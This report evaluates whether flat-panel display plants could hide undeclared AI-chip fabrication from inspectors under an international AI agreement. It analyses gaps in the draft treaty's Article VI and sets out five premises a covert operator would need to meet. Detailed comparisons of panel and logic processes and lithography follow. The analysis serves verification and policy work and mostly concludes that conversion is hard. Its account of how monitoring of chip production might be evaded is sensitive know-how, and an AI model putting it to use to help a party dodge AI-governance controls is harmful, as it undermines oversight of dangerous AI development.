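# Flat-panel display fabs compared with advanced logic fabs as possible cover sites

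## Why a display plant might be used to hide chip production

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, is a factory that makes computer chips. It starts with wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that measure 300 mm across in modern plants. Machines repeatedly deposit thin films on each wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted material, until the wafer holds dozens or hundreds of finished chips ready to be cut apart. The industry groups its manufacturing processes into generations called process nodes, which it names in nanometres, such as 28 nm, 7 nm and 5 nm. The number once matched a dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch that does a chip's computing. It is now mostly a label, but a smaller number still means more transistors in the same area and less energy per operation.

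A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so chipmakers work in a cleanroom, a hall with constantly filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and humidity. The shell is the building, including its structure, cleanroom and basic services but not the production tools.

Display fabs, or panel plants, also need large cleanrooms. Like chip fabs, they deposit films and pattern them with light, but they work on sheets of glass up to about three metres on a side, and their circuits are coarse switches that control pixels. From outside, the two kinds of plant look much alike, and their shells are similar enough to have a resale market. In *Display makers exit old LCD plants as chipmakers hunt cleanrooms*, Kuo and Chen reported in February 2026 that chip companies including TSMC, Micron and SK Hynix had shown strong interest in older plants that panel makers were selling. If a chipmaker can move into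 a panel plant openly, a state or company that had promised not to make certain chips might try to move into one secretly.

### Why agreements would track chips

Such a promise could form part of an international agreement to limit the development of AI. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, working together. These are logic chips, which perform computations, rather than memory chips, which store data. Manufacturers make them with advanced processes (here, the 7-nanometre class or finer). Unlike algorithms and data, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and few factories can make.

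*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises verifiers against relying on counts of data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a verifier would have to find small clusters as well as large ones. A state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 chips each, if it had the chips. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. MIRI's *Summary* of their paper, from March 2026, repeats the advice and adds that many data centres never train AI.

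*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited uses, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding chips that are already hidden. Finding hidden chips is the weakest of these. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, but one with the power of 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container. If no new chips can escape, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement begins. With a secret fab, one search would no longer be enough, because the fab could keep supplying data centres that satellites cannot pick out.

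Proposals for such agreements nonetheless deal more with chips leaving known factories than with unknown factories. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include some form of production tracking, three include inspections of fabs, and two include export controls on fab equipment. One of the three with inspections is the 2024 paper *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. It proposes that inspectors establish how many chips a plant makes and of what kind, which presupposes a list of plants to visit.

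### Whether Article VI reaches a display plant

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs, gather AI chips into declared data centres and monitor the production of new ones. Under Article VI of their draft treaty, the coalition's technical body would monitor plants that it determines to be "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Monitoring would begin with the fabrication of logic chips and of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. It would continue through testing, packaging (cutting the wafer into chips and joining them to each other and to a carrier) and assembly, until each chip was in a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever the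 technical body could not track it.

A working panel plant does not produce AI chips as the draft defines them. The draft treats AI chips as a subset of "advanced computer chips", which it defines as integrated circuits made on a 28-nanometre process or better, and the circuits on display glass are far coarser. The answer therefore depends on the word "potentially", and the draft leaves the precise definitions to a future annex.

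On a narrow reading, a plant potentially produces AI chips only if the tools already installed in it could make them, which excludes display plants. On a broad reading, a plant also qualifies if its building could hold such tools after a refit. That would cover display plants, but it might also cover any other large cleanroom, and the list could grow too long for the inspectorate to handle. The narrow reading seems closer to what the drafters intended. In their notes, they suggest starting with memory production, logic fabrication and the later steps, together with key inputs such as lithography machines. They do not include empty or convertible buildings among these starting points.

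Article VI's clause on changes of use covers only plants that are already monitored. When a monitored chip plant closes or switches to other work, such as making displays, the technical body oversees the change, and the duty to monitor then ends. The clause would not apply to a display plant that became a chip fab, because nobody was monitoring it before. That plant would come under the article only after the technical body determined that it was, or might be, making AI chips, which a cover is meant to prevent.

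A former panel plant is also a declared site if AI chips are packaged there, because Article VI covers packaging. Asia Business Daily reported in February 2026 that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced logic chips, packages and tests chips in a plant it acquired from the panel maker Innolux.

The draft's rules on equipment cover some of what its rules on buildings miss. Any transfer of machines for making AI chips, even between members, would need the consent of the coalition's Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. Shipping such machines to a plant would therefore need approval even if the plant was presented as a panel factory. However, the draft does not restrict trade between members in equipment for other advanced chips, and according to its notes, some of the same processes make both AI chips and smartphone chips. How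 much the equipment rule covers again depends on an annex.

### The argument from a narrow supply chain

Scher and colleagues doubt that a covert fab is the most likely way for their agreement to fail, because the world's AI chips depend on so few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of these chips. TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and makes most AI chips on versions of its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants support. One Dutch company, ASML, builds all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They argue that such a supply chain is relatively easy to monitor and hard to copy in secret, although they note that China's emerging domestic chain already produces some notable AI chips.

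Koopmanschap and Barten state that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today, because a plant of the necessary size and complexity is infeasible to build in secret. They expect this to remain true for some years, then to become less so as AI methods improve, because a dangerous system will need less computing power and a smaller, simpler fab would be enough. They do not estimate the size of such a fab, but they think it would still be easier to find than the data centres it supplied. Scher and Thiergart also judge that building a covert chip supply chain "appears very difficult", though they have low confidence in most of the estimates in the table where this judgement appears.

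The case that covert chip production would be difficult is persuasive for the newest chips. It is weaker for a violator content with older ones, which can be made without the EUV machines that only ASML makes. Part of the case is that satellites can see a fab being built, which Scher and Thiergart list among the ways to find unregistered plants. An existing display plant already has a building, a power supply and an innocent explanation for both, but it lacks the other things covert production would require, above all the wafer tools. The cover hypothesis is worth testing because using such a plant would remove one obstacle to covert production, and the test should address how much of the difficulty that obstacle accounts for.

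### What counts as a cover site

In this report, a cover site is a plant with a real or plausible declared business that also houses undeclared chip production. The owner hides the chip production but not the building.

A display plant operates in plain view, unlike an underground hall or other site whose existence is secret. A search for unexplained buildings or power use may expose a hidden site, but it will pass over a display plant because panel production accounts for both.

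A cover site also differs from a known fab with a disguised owner. DIGITIMES reported in May 2025 that a Chinese semiconductor plant the *Financial Times* had identified as Huawei's probably belonged to another company, SWX. Outsiders disagreed about who was behind the plant but agreed that it was a chip plant. Disguising the owner can defeat sanctions aimed at a named company, but it makes little difference to a rule like Article VI, which applies to plants based on what they make.

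A display plant used as cover also differs from a declared fab that makes more chips than it declares. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) distinguishes under-reported output from declared machines, undeclared machines inside a declared fab, and production at an undeclared fab. In the first two cases, inspectors already have access and can count what leaves. A display plant used as cover belongs in the third, but Baker's first remedy there is to look for signs of secret construction, and a display plant can be built openly. His other remedies, watching the suppliers of chipmaking equipment and inspecting suspect sites on demand, would still apply.

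Nuclear history gives some reason to take undeclared sites seriously. Baker found that the older system of international safeguards, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones, although every weapons programme involved came to light or ended before it produced a weapon. Cover stories also seem fragile. Syria told inspectors that some material was for hospital radiation-therapy rooms, but the shipping documents indicated that it was for acid filtration. A panel plant would provide better cover because it would have real customers and real deliveries of gases and chemicals, but its operators would have to keep far more paperwork consistent.

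### The five premises

For a panel plant to work as a cover site for advanced chips, five things must all be true.

1. The shell is good enough, or its owner can make it so. The air must be clean enough, the floor still and strong enough, and any upgrade must look like something a panel maker would do.
2. The line fits. A wafer line is the full set of tools that turns blank 300 mm wafers into finished, uncut chips. It needs room for itself and its supporting equipment, and enough of the display business must survive beside it to keep the cover believable.
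3. The owner can get the tools, whether by buying wafer tools, diverting them from another plant or adapting display tools. The narrow supply chain weighs most heavily here.
4. The staff can run it. Either display engineers can learn the work or experienced chip engineers can join them.
5. The result stays unnoticed and yields enough chips to matter. A larger line makes more chips, but it also needs more power, more deliveries and more people who know.

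The hypothesis fails for a given plant if any one of its five premises is false, so moderate doubts about several of them add up. If each premise independently had a 70 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about 17 per cent. These figures are only an illustration, and the premises are not independent. A country with its own makers of wafer tools is likely to have experienced chip engineers too, so the premises about tools and staff will tend to be both true or both false. The hypothesis may therefore be much more plausible in some countries than in others, even for identical buildings.

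The literature on verifying AI agreements does not settle any of the five. It discusses covert chip production in general terms and hardly mentions display plants. Scher and Thiergart leave the details of tracking the supply chain to later work, and *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, a survey of techniques for checking fabs, is about whether chips have been tampered with. The trade press does cover chipmakers taking over display plants, but these are open purchases by well-known companies. Much of the answer therefore has to be inferred from engineering requirements and from what chipmakers have done with the panel plants they bought.

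## How display panels and logic chips are made

The more panel and chip production have in common, the more of a panel plant a hidden wafer line could use. Both use the same basic cycle of deposition, printing and etching, but they differ in most other ways, starting with the size of the object the machines work on.

### Glass sizes and the plants that run them

Panel makers cut many screens from one sheet of glass, called the mother glass, and classify their production lines by its size. The generation number refers to that size, not to the technology, as bit-tech pointed out in its coverage of a new glass plant in Hefei, China. A Gen 6 line for phone screens often makes better transistors than a Gen 10.5 line for televisions.

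| Generation | Sheet (mm) | Area (m²) | 300 mm wafers of equal area | Typical products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen 6 | 1,500 × 1,850 | 2.8 | 39 | Phone screens |
| Gen 8.5 | 2,200 × 2,500 | 5.5 | 78 | Televisions up to about 55 inches, monitors |
| Gen 8.6, LCD | 2,250 × 2,600 | 5.9 | 83 | 50- and 58-inch televisions, monitors, laptops |
| Gen 8.6, OLED | 2,290 × 2,620 | 6.0 | 85 | Laptops, tablets |
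| Gen 10.5 | 2,940 × 3,370 | 9.9 | 140 | 65- and 75-inch televisions |

The last column is calculated from the dimensions of the sheet and the wafer. A Gen 10.5 sheet measures 2.94 × 3.37 metres, so its area is 9.9 square metres. That is 140 times the area of a 300 mm wafer, which has a radius of 0.15 metres and covers π × 0.15² = 0.071 square metres.

Small differences in sheet size between generations matter commercially because each sheet has to be cut into whole panels. A Gen 8.6 sheet is only 4 per cent longer than a Gen 8.5 sheet but holds six 58-inch panels instead of three. Gen 10.5 suits the largest televisions. Applied Materials (2016), an American maker of deposition equipment, counted six 75-inch panels to a sheet when it sold tools to the Chinese company BOE for the first Gen 10.5 line. The glassmaker Corning put one of its Gen 10.5 plants beside BOE's factory in Wuhan to deliver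 the three-metre sheets directly.

Gen 8.5 and Gen 10.5 lines now run mainly in mainland China. TCL Technology's *Interim Report 2025* (2025) lists four Gen 8.5 LCD lines, including one in Suzhou and one in Guangzhou, and two Gen 10.5 lines (which TCL calls G11) in Shenzhen. BOE has Gen 8.5 lines in Beijing, Hefei, Chongqing and Fuzhou, and Gen 10.5 lines in Hefei and Wuhan. The Korean trade paper The Elec reported in 2021 that Sharp, a Japanese company, had a Gen 10.5 plant in Guangzhou.

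These lines process a far larger area of material than any chip plant. The Gen 8.5 line in Guangzhou, which TCL bought from LG Display in 2025, has a capacity of 180,000 sheets a month, or nearly 1 million square metres of glass. A very large logic fab that starts 100,000 wafers a month processes about 7,000 square metres of silicon.

Outside mainland China, the LCD business has been shrinking. 虎嗅网's *显示面板产业涨价落地* (2026), an article from a Chinese business site, puts mainland companies' share of the market for LCD television panels at 72.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. It also reports that Samsung Display ended LCD production in 2022, Sharp's Sakai subsidiary stopped making large panels in 2024, and Japan Display closed its LCD line in Tottori in 2025. According to a notice from the research firm TrendForce, carried by I-Connect007, Sharp announced in February 2026 that it would halt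 its Gen 8 plant at Kameyama in August and look for a buyer.

In China, a violator could find working display plants whose real customers and output would provide cover, but tools already take up floor space there. Closed plants in Japan have more free space but would be weaker cover, because they have no panel shipments to explain their power use and deliveries.

### From bare glass to a finished LCD

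A liquid-crystal display works as a grid of tiny shutters in front of a lamp. Each coloured dot, or subpixel, has a thin-film transistor (TFT) that charges a transparent electrode. The charge turns the liquid crystal above the electrode, which controls how much light passes. A 4K television has about 25 million subpixels. The four stages of production are called array, colour filter, cell and module.

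The array stage, which puts the transistors on the glass, is the part that resembles chipmaking. Machines deposit a film over the whole sheet and coat it with photoresist, a light-sensitive polymer. They shine light onto the resist through a photomask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. A developer washes away the exposed resist, an etching step removes the film in the openings, and a solvent strips off the remaining resist before machines deposit the next film.

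The classic process for amorphous silicon, the cheapest transistor material, repeats this round five times, with one mask for each:

1. **Gate.** The first metal layer forms the electrode that switches the transistor on and off.
2. **Island.** An insulating film of silicon nitride covers the gate, followed by a film of amorphous silicon. Etching reduces the silicon to a small island over each gate.
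3. **Source and drain.** A second metal layer forms the two terminals between which current flows, together with the lines that carry the picture signal.
4. **Contact hole.** A protective film covers the transistor, and etching opens a hole down to the drain.
5. **Pixel electrode.** Indium tin oxide, a transparent conductor, fills the hole and spreads over the subpixel.

Many producers have cut the count to four by using one mask of graded transparency for both the island and the metal above it.

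A second sheet of glass carries the colour filter. Similar coating and exposure steps add a black grid, then red, green and blue patches that line up with the subpixels. In the cell stage, machines coat both sheets with a film that orients the liquid-crystal molecules, draw a bead of sealant around each future screen and place drops of liquid crystal inside the bead. They press the two sheets together in a vacuum, harden the sealant with ultraviolet light and cut the joined sheets into panels.

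The module stage adds the backlight, circuit boards and driver chips, which feed the picture signal to the panel. The driver chips arrive finished from wafer fabs, so even an ordinary display plant receives chips. Module work needs no array line, and many companies do it in separate factories. TCL Technology counts eleven panel lines and five module factories in its display business. A plant described as a display factory may therefore lack the large process cleanroom that makes panel plants interesting as cover, and an inspectorate listing sites would need to know which stages are done at each one.

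### What OLED adds

In an OLED (organic light-emitting diode) screen, the subpixels emit their own light, so the panel needs neither liquid crystal nor a backlight. The transistors must meet stricter requirements, because the brightness of each subpixel depends on the current its transistor supplies. Each subpixel needs at least two transistors and a capacitor, according to Cunningham's *A Process for Using Oxide TFTs over LTPS TFTs for OLED-TV Manufacturing*. A drift of only 0.1 volts in a transistor's turn-on voltage can cause visible flaws in the picture.

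Amorphous silicon, whose atoms have no regular order, conducts too poorly for this. Its mobility, a measure of how easily electrons move through it, is about 1 square centimetre per volt-second or less. OLED makers use two better materials, sometimes together.

Low-temperature polysilicon (LTPS) begins as a film of amorphous silicon. Ultraviolet laser pulses melt the film for a tiny fraction of a second, and it solidifies into small crystals while the glass underneath stays cool. This laser annealing raises mobility to between 50 and 100, by Cunningham's figures. The other material is a metal oxide, usually of indium, gallium and zinc, which machines can deposit over very large sheets without the laser step. Cunningham set a mobility target of more than 30 for its use in fast televisions.

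The light-emitting layers come next. In the established method, a vacuum chamber heats organic compounds until they evaporate, and the vapour passes through a fine metal mask onto the glass. This mask is a stencil with holes, unlike the photomasks used in the array stage. BOE uses this method on its new Gen 8.6 line in Chengdu, according to IT之家's *京东方：2026年行业内第8.6代OLED产线陆续开始量产* (2026), a technology site's summary of what the company told investors. Its panels combine polysilicon and oxide transistors in the backplane, the layer of circuitry behind the pixels, and have stacked light emitters, which use less power and last longer.

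Other Chinese companies are trying to avoid the stencil. TCL CSOT, TCL's panel subsidiary, has begun building a Gen 8.6 line that will print the organic material like ink, with a planned capacity of 22,500 sheets a month (TCL CSOT 2025). The line's main structure was complete by May 2026 (TCL CSOT 2026). A third company, Visionox, defines the pixels by photolithography, which 虎嗅网 rates as the riskiest of the three routes. Photolithography makes OLED production a little more like chipmaking, but the pixels are still far larger than anything on a logic chip.

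Finally, the organic layers need a seal against moisture and oxygen, which destroy them. Cunningham describes a seal of alternating thin films, which Applied Materials' equipment deposits below 100 °C because higher temperatures would damage the organic material. Process temperatures therefore fall towards the end of an OLED line.

The choice of transistor largely determines how many photomasks the backplane needs. Cunningham gives six for an oxide backplane and ten for polysilicon. Cunningham is a marketing manager at a company that sells equipment for oxide, but other work supports a difference of roughly that size. *A Novel TFT Architecture for Application to Mini-LED and Micro-LED Display* (Luo, Yao and colleagues, 2022) presents an oxide array made with five masks, while a conventional polysilicon process with both n-type and p-type transistors takes nine. Developers have reduced the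 polysilicon process to six. A backplane that combines polysilicon and oxide transistors needs more masks than one that uses either alone.

### How an advanced logic chip is made

A panel line uses glass only as a support for the films above it, whereas a logic fab makes its transistors out of the wafer, a slice of a single, almost flawless silicon crystal. Transistors in the 7-nanometre class are usually FinFETs, in which current flows along a thin upright fin of silicon and the gate wraps around three sides of the fin. The process flow below leaves out hundreds of cleaning and measuring steps.

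1. **Isolation.** Etching cuts trenches into the wafer and leaves rows of fins standing. Silicon dioxide fills the trenches, and a polishing machine grinds the surface flat with a chemical slurry. A further etch lowers the oxide until the upper part of each fin stands clear.
2. **Implantation.** An accelerator fires atoms of elements such as boron or phosphorus into the silicon. These impurities, called dopants, determine whether a region will carry current by negative or positive charges.
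3. **Temporary gate, source and drain.** A strip of polysilicon goes across the fins to hold the place of the gate. Next to it, machines etch away part of each fin and grow new crystal in the gap, atom by atom in line with the crystal below. This growth is called epitaxy.
4. **Anneal.** Lamps or lasers heat the wafer to more than 1,000 °C, for anything from about a second down to a millisecond. The heat repairs the damage from implantation and lets the dopants settle into the crystal, where they become electrically active. A longer exposure would let them spread and blur the transistor. Fabs anneal at several points in the flow.
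5. **Final gate.** Etching removes the temporary strip. In its place machines build an insulator based on hafnium oxide, one atomic layer at a time, and add several thin metals.
6. **Contacts.** Etching opens narrow holes to each source, drain and gate, and metal such as tungsten or cobalt fills them.
7. **Metal layers.** A dozen or more levels of wiring join the transistors into circuits. For most levels, etching cuts channels into an insulator, a plating bath fills them with copper, and polishing removes the excess. Each level has to be flat before the next can go on.

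Chipmakers rarely publish exact mask counts, but the usual industry estimates are 40 to 50 masks for chips at 28 nanometres and around 80 for 7-nanometre-class chips made without extreme-ultraviolet machines. A fab without these machines has to split the finest layers into several exposures, each with its own mask. A violator cut off from them would therefore need a longer production line to make the same chip.

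| Product | Photomasks |
|---|---|
| Amorphous-silicon backplane | 4–5 |
| Oxide backplane | 5–6 |
| Polysilicon backplane | 9–10, in reduced versions 6 |
| 28 nm logic | 40–50 |
| 7 nm-class logic without EUV | About 80 |

An advanced wafer goes through roughly a thousand steps, including deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection for every layer, and spends about three months in the fab. It passes through the lithography area dozens of times, so a logic fab needs many more tool visits per square metre of product than a panel plant does.

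### Heat, crystals and missing steps

The biggest difference between the two processes is temperature. Display glass begins to relax at roughly 650 to 700 °C, far below the temperature of a dopant anneal. Even well below that range, glass shrinks slightly when it is heated and cooled. If a Gen 6 sheet 1.85 metres long shrank by ten parts per million, its ends would move about 18 micrometres closer together, and the next layer would no longer line up with the one below. Producers therefore deposit amorphous silicon at around 300 to 350 °C and keep even polysilicon lines below about 600 °C. The laser can heat one thin film above this limit, but the sheet as a whole must stay below it.

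Quartz can withstand the heat, and makers of small projector panels have used it to produce high-temperature polysilicon. But quartz is far too expensive for televisions.

Toolmakers designed the chambers of a display line for glass, and those chambers cannot heat a silicon wafer enough to form its transistors. The wafer itself would survive every step on the line, because silicon melts at 1,414 °C.

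The second major difference is the crystal structure of the silicon. Electron mobility is about 1,400 cm²/V·s in bulk single-crystal silicon and still several hundred in a working transistor. In polysilicon, the boundaries between crystals impede electrons, and because these boundaries fall in different places in each transistor, the transistors behave slightly differently. A display can correct for this with extra transistors in each pixel, but such corrections would be impractical in a processor with billions of much smaller transistors.

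A processor can be made on glass, but it would fall far short of an AI chip. In 2002 Sharp built a version of the Z80, an eight-bit processor from the 1970s, out of thin-film transistors. A 75-inch 4K LCD has about 16 pixel transistors per square millimetre, whereas Nvidia's H100 has nearly 100 million. A panel plant that made logic on its own glass, with its own tools, would pose no threat to an agreement on AI chips.

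Some logic steps also have no real counterpart on a display line. An ordinary panel plant has no machines for growing crystalline silicon by epitaxy, annealing above 1,000 °C or building a hafnium-oxide gate. It also does not polish each level flat with slurry, as a logic fab must to stack its many layers of copper wiring. A panel needs only a few metal layers.

The two processes overlap somewhat, however. Polysilicon display lines implant dopants, although they activate them at temperatures that glass can withstand. They also use lasers on silicon. A polysilicon OLED plant is therefore closer to a chip plant than an amorphous-silicon LCD plant is, and its engineers will know more about what a wafer line requires. Most of the large, old LCD plants now closing are amorphous-silicon plants.

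### Why a new recipe is not enough

The recipe for a process step is the set of gases, pressure, temperature, power and time that engineers choose for it. Changing the recipe can make a film thicker or alter its composition, but it cannot make a chamber hotter than its heaters and seals allow, let an exposure tool print finer features than its optics were designed for, or make up for a machine the line lacks.

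Wafers would not fit a display line's handling system, which moves thin rectangular sheets on rollers, air cushions and robot forks several metres long. The line's deposition chambers spread gas evenly over the whole sheet, and the one Cunningham describes can coat up to nine square metres at a time. Wafer tools take discs from sealed pods that hold 25 and process them one by one or in small batches.

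An operator could try to get round this by laying wafers on a carrier the size of a glass sheet. A carrier the size of a Gen 10.5 sheet would hold 99 wafers in plain rows. This might work for a simple coating. But the exposure tool aligns its pattern to marks on one rigid sheet, and each wafer would sit at a slightly different position and angle. The resulting error would be far too large for fine circuits, which the tool's optics cannot print anyway.

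Contamination is also a problem. Display lines use indium, zinc, molybdenum and often copper in their films. Traces of metal that are harmless on glass can ruin transistors in a silicon crystal, and copper moves through silicon especially fast. Logic fabs therefore keep the tools that touch bare transistors strictly separate from those that handle copper. Cleaning an old display chamber to that standard might well take more work than replacing it.

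Conversion to advanced logic therefore means installing a new line. That takes a long time even for a panel maker working openly on its own kind of product. BOE began moving tools into its Chengdu plant in May 2025, as IT之家 noted, and lit up the first screens that December. 李 (2026), in *显示领域重要突破 京东方“中尺寸柔性显示产线”成都量产*, reported for Xinhua that mass production began on 17 June 2026, almost thirteen months after the first tools arrived. A logic line would need tools installed and tuned for many more steps.

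BOE's entry into chipmaking is further evidence of this. The company has one of the world's largest fleets of glass lines, but its chip fab will use 12-inch (300 mm) wafers. Chen (2026), in *BOE, Chinese panel makers' chip push tightens the squeeze on South Korea*, reported that the fab was due to begin mass production in the second half of 2026.

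## Micron-scale and nanometre-scale lithography

Scanners, the machines that expose photoresist through a mask, are among the hardest equipment in a panel plant to adapt to advanced logic. Panel scanners print lines 1 to 3 micrometres (µm) wide. The scanners for the critical layers of advanced chips print lines 8 to 38 nanometres wide, tens to hundreds of times finer.

### From mask to surface

In chipmaking, the mask usually carries the pattern at four times its final size, so a 40-nanometre line on the wafer is 160 nanometres wide on the mask, and small errors in the mask shrink along with the pattern. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, describes how the optics shrink the image and focus it on the wafer, which then moves slightly for the next exposure. ASML gives 26 × 33 millimetres as the largest field its standard EUV scanners can expose at once, which is just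 big enough for the largest AI chips. One layer of one wafer takes around a hundred exposures.

Panel scanners project the mask pattern at full size. Every model in Nikon's *Lineup*, the company's list of its current panel machines, has a projection magnification of 1:1. The mask is therefore drawn to the same scale as the screen and can be more than a metre across. No single lens could cover that width, so Nikon sets several projection lenses side by side and controls them to act as one giant lens (Nikon, 2025). The glass plate passes under this array four times.

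### The finest line a scanner can print

One formula, the Rayleigh criterion, gives the resolution of any projection scanner:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the width of the narrowest line that the scanner can print with an equal space beside it. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. k₁ covers everything else, including the resist, the mask and the angle of illumination. ASML puts the physical lower limit of k₁ at 0.25.

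An immersion scanner uses deep-ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres and holds a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows a numerical aperture of 1.35, as listed in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*. At the limiting k₁ of 0.25, the narrowest line would be 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 = 36 nanometres. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists a resolution of 38 nanometres for a machine of this type, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.27, so better processing could narrow the line by only about 2 nanometres.

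EUV scanners use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which they focus with mirrors because lenses would absorb it. According to ASML, scanners with a numerical aperture of 0.33 print 13-nanometre lines, which corresponds to a k₁ of 0.32. ASML's *TWINSCAN EXE:5200B* gives a resolution of 8 nanometres for a newer type with a numerical aperture of 0.55.

Nikon publishes the wavelength and resolution of its panel scanners but not their numerical aperture, which has to be calculated from the formula. The FX-88S, for Gen 8 plates, uses the 365-nanometre light of a mercury lamp and prints 1.5-micrometre lines. If k₁ is 0.5, a comfortable value for mass production, the aperture is 0.5 × 365 / 1,500 = 0.12. Even at the limiting k₁, those lenses could print lines no finer than 0.76 micrometres.

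Nikon's highest-resolution panel tool, the FX-6AS for Gen 6 plates, comes fairly close to that limit. It prints 1.0-micrometre lines with a phase-shift mask, which offsets the light waves from neighbouring openings so that they cancel between the openings. If the tool's aperture is also about 0.12, its k₁ is 0.33.

The FX-88S prints lines 39 times wider than the immersion scanner does, mainly because its aperture is smaller. By the formula, the aperture accounts for a factor of 11, and the longer wavelength and looser k₁ account for a factor of 1.9 each. Replacing the lamp with a 193-nanometre laser would only narrow the lines to about 0.8 micrometres, even if the lenses could transmit the light. An operator who wanted finer lines would need different optics, which would no longer suit a large sheet of glass.

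### Why panel makers accept coarse lines

A wider aperture reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. That range is roughly λ / NA², so doubling the aperture, which halves the line width, cuts the depth of focus to a quarter. The depth of focus is about 25 micrometres for a panel scanner with an aperture of 0.12 and about 0.1 micrometres for an immersion scanner.

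A silicon wafer clamped to a precision table can stay flat to within a tenth of a micrometre across a small exposure field. A sheet of display glass, about half a millimetre thick and up to three metres long, is much less flat, and the mask sags as well. Nikon's *FX-103SH/103S FPD Lithography Systems* (2024), a brochure for its Gen 10.5 tools, describes a focusing system that corrects for both. This is possible because the image is coarse enough to tolerate some error.

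Televisions do not need lines finer than 3 micrometres. On a 75-inch 4K screen, each subpixel is about 140 micrometres wide, so a 3-micrometre line takes up only 2 per cent of its width. Phone screens have much smaller subpixels, which is why the panel tools with the finest resolution handle Gen 6 glass.

In return, panel makers get speed. Nikon (2018) calculated that its Gen 10.5 scanners could expose 65-inch panels at a rate of 480 an hour. The table compares Nikon's figures with ASML's, giving resolution and overlay in nanometres. Overlay is the error in aligning one printed layer with the layer beneath it. The EUV overlay figures come from two articles by the Dutch trade journalist Paul van Gerven. *ASML's high-NA EUV technology is seeping into low-NA tools* gives 0.9 nanometres for the NXE:3800E, and *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML's EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner* (2025)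 gives 0.7 for the EXE:5200B. The last column is the area of the plate or wafer multiplied by the hourly rate.

| Scanner | Works on | Resolution (nm) | Overlay (nm) | Rate | Area per hour (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikon FX-103S | Gen 10.5 glass | 3,000 | ±500 | 60 s a plate | 590 |
| Nikon FX-103SH | Gen 10.5 glass | 2,200 | ±500 | 60 s a plate | 590 |
| Nikon FX-88S | Gen 8 glass | 1,500 | ±400 | 47 s a plate | 420 |
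| Nikon FX-88SL | Gen 8 glass | 1,500 | ±300 | 39 s a plate | 550 |
| Nikon FX-6AS | Gen 6 glass | 1,000 | ±230 | 42 s a plate | 240 |
| ASML NXT:1980Fi, immersion | 300 mm wafers | 38 | 2.5 | 330 wafers an hour | 23 |
| ASML NXE:3800E, EUV | 300 mm wafers | 13 | 0.9 | 220 wafers an hour | 16 |
| ASML EXE:5200B, EUV | 300 mm wafers | 8 | 0.7 | 175 wafers an hour | 12 |

The EXE:5200B's rate is less certain than the others. Van Gerven (2026), in *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*, reported 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing.

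An immersion scanner would need about 25 minutes to expose a Gen 10.5 plate, if it could hold one, while the FX-103S needs one minute. But area is a misleading measure of how much circuitry a machine prints. If each surface is divided into squares as wide as the narrowest line its machine can print, the NXT:1980Fi covers about 65 times as many squares an hour as the FX-88SL.

ASML's XT:260 scanner, which uses 365-nanometre light, is a small step towards panel lithography. It shrinks the mask pattern by a factor of two instead of four, so it exposes a larger area at once. ASML intends it partly for chip packaging, where coarse wiring is acceptable. Nikon is also applying its experience with panels to packaging.

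### Overlay

Even with perfect optics, a panel scanner would be useless for advanced logic because it could not meet the overlay requirement, which is how accurately one layer must be placed on another.

The tightest wires in a 7-nanometre-class chip repeat every 40 nanometres, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*. That distance, the pitch, includes one wire and one gap. The FX-6AS has the best overlay of Nikon's panel tools, at ±230 nanometres, so a hole meant to connect to one wire could land almost six wires away. On the FX-103S the error could reach twelve wires. On ASML's immersion tools it is a small fraction of a wire. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2100i* lists 0.9 nanometres when one machine prints both layers and 1.3 when two machines share the work. The two companies may measure overlay slightly differently, but that could not explain a more than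 hundredfold difference.

Display designers allow for poor overlay by making the target bigger. If a metal contact has to touch a silicon island, they draw the island wide enough for the contact to land on it even when the layers are misaligned by half a micrometre. Doing this on a chip would lose the benefit of fine lines. If a scanner could print 20-nanometre lines but only align them to within 230 nanometres, every contact would need a landing pad about 480 nanometres wide, and the chip would be hardly denser than one from the early 1990s.

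Panel scanners are precise. An error of 0.3 micrometres across a plate 2.62 metres long is about one part in nine million. But a scanner for advanced chips achieves roughly one part in 230 million across a wafer, and it works on a much more stable material. Display glass expands by about three parts per million per degree, so a Gen 10.5 plate grows by about 10 micrometres for each degree of warming. A change of a twentieth of a degree can use up the whole overlay allowance unless the scanner measures and corrects it. Heating in earlier process steps also permanently distorts the glass, which is one reason Nikon controls each lens in the array separately.

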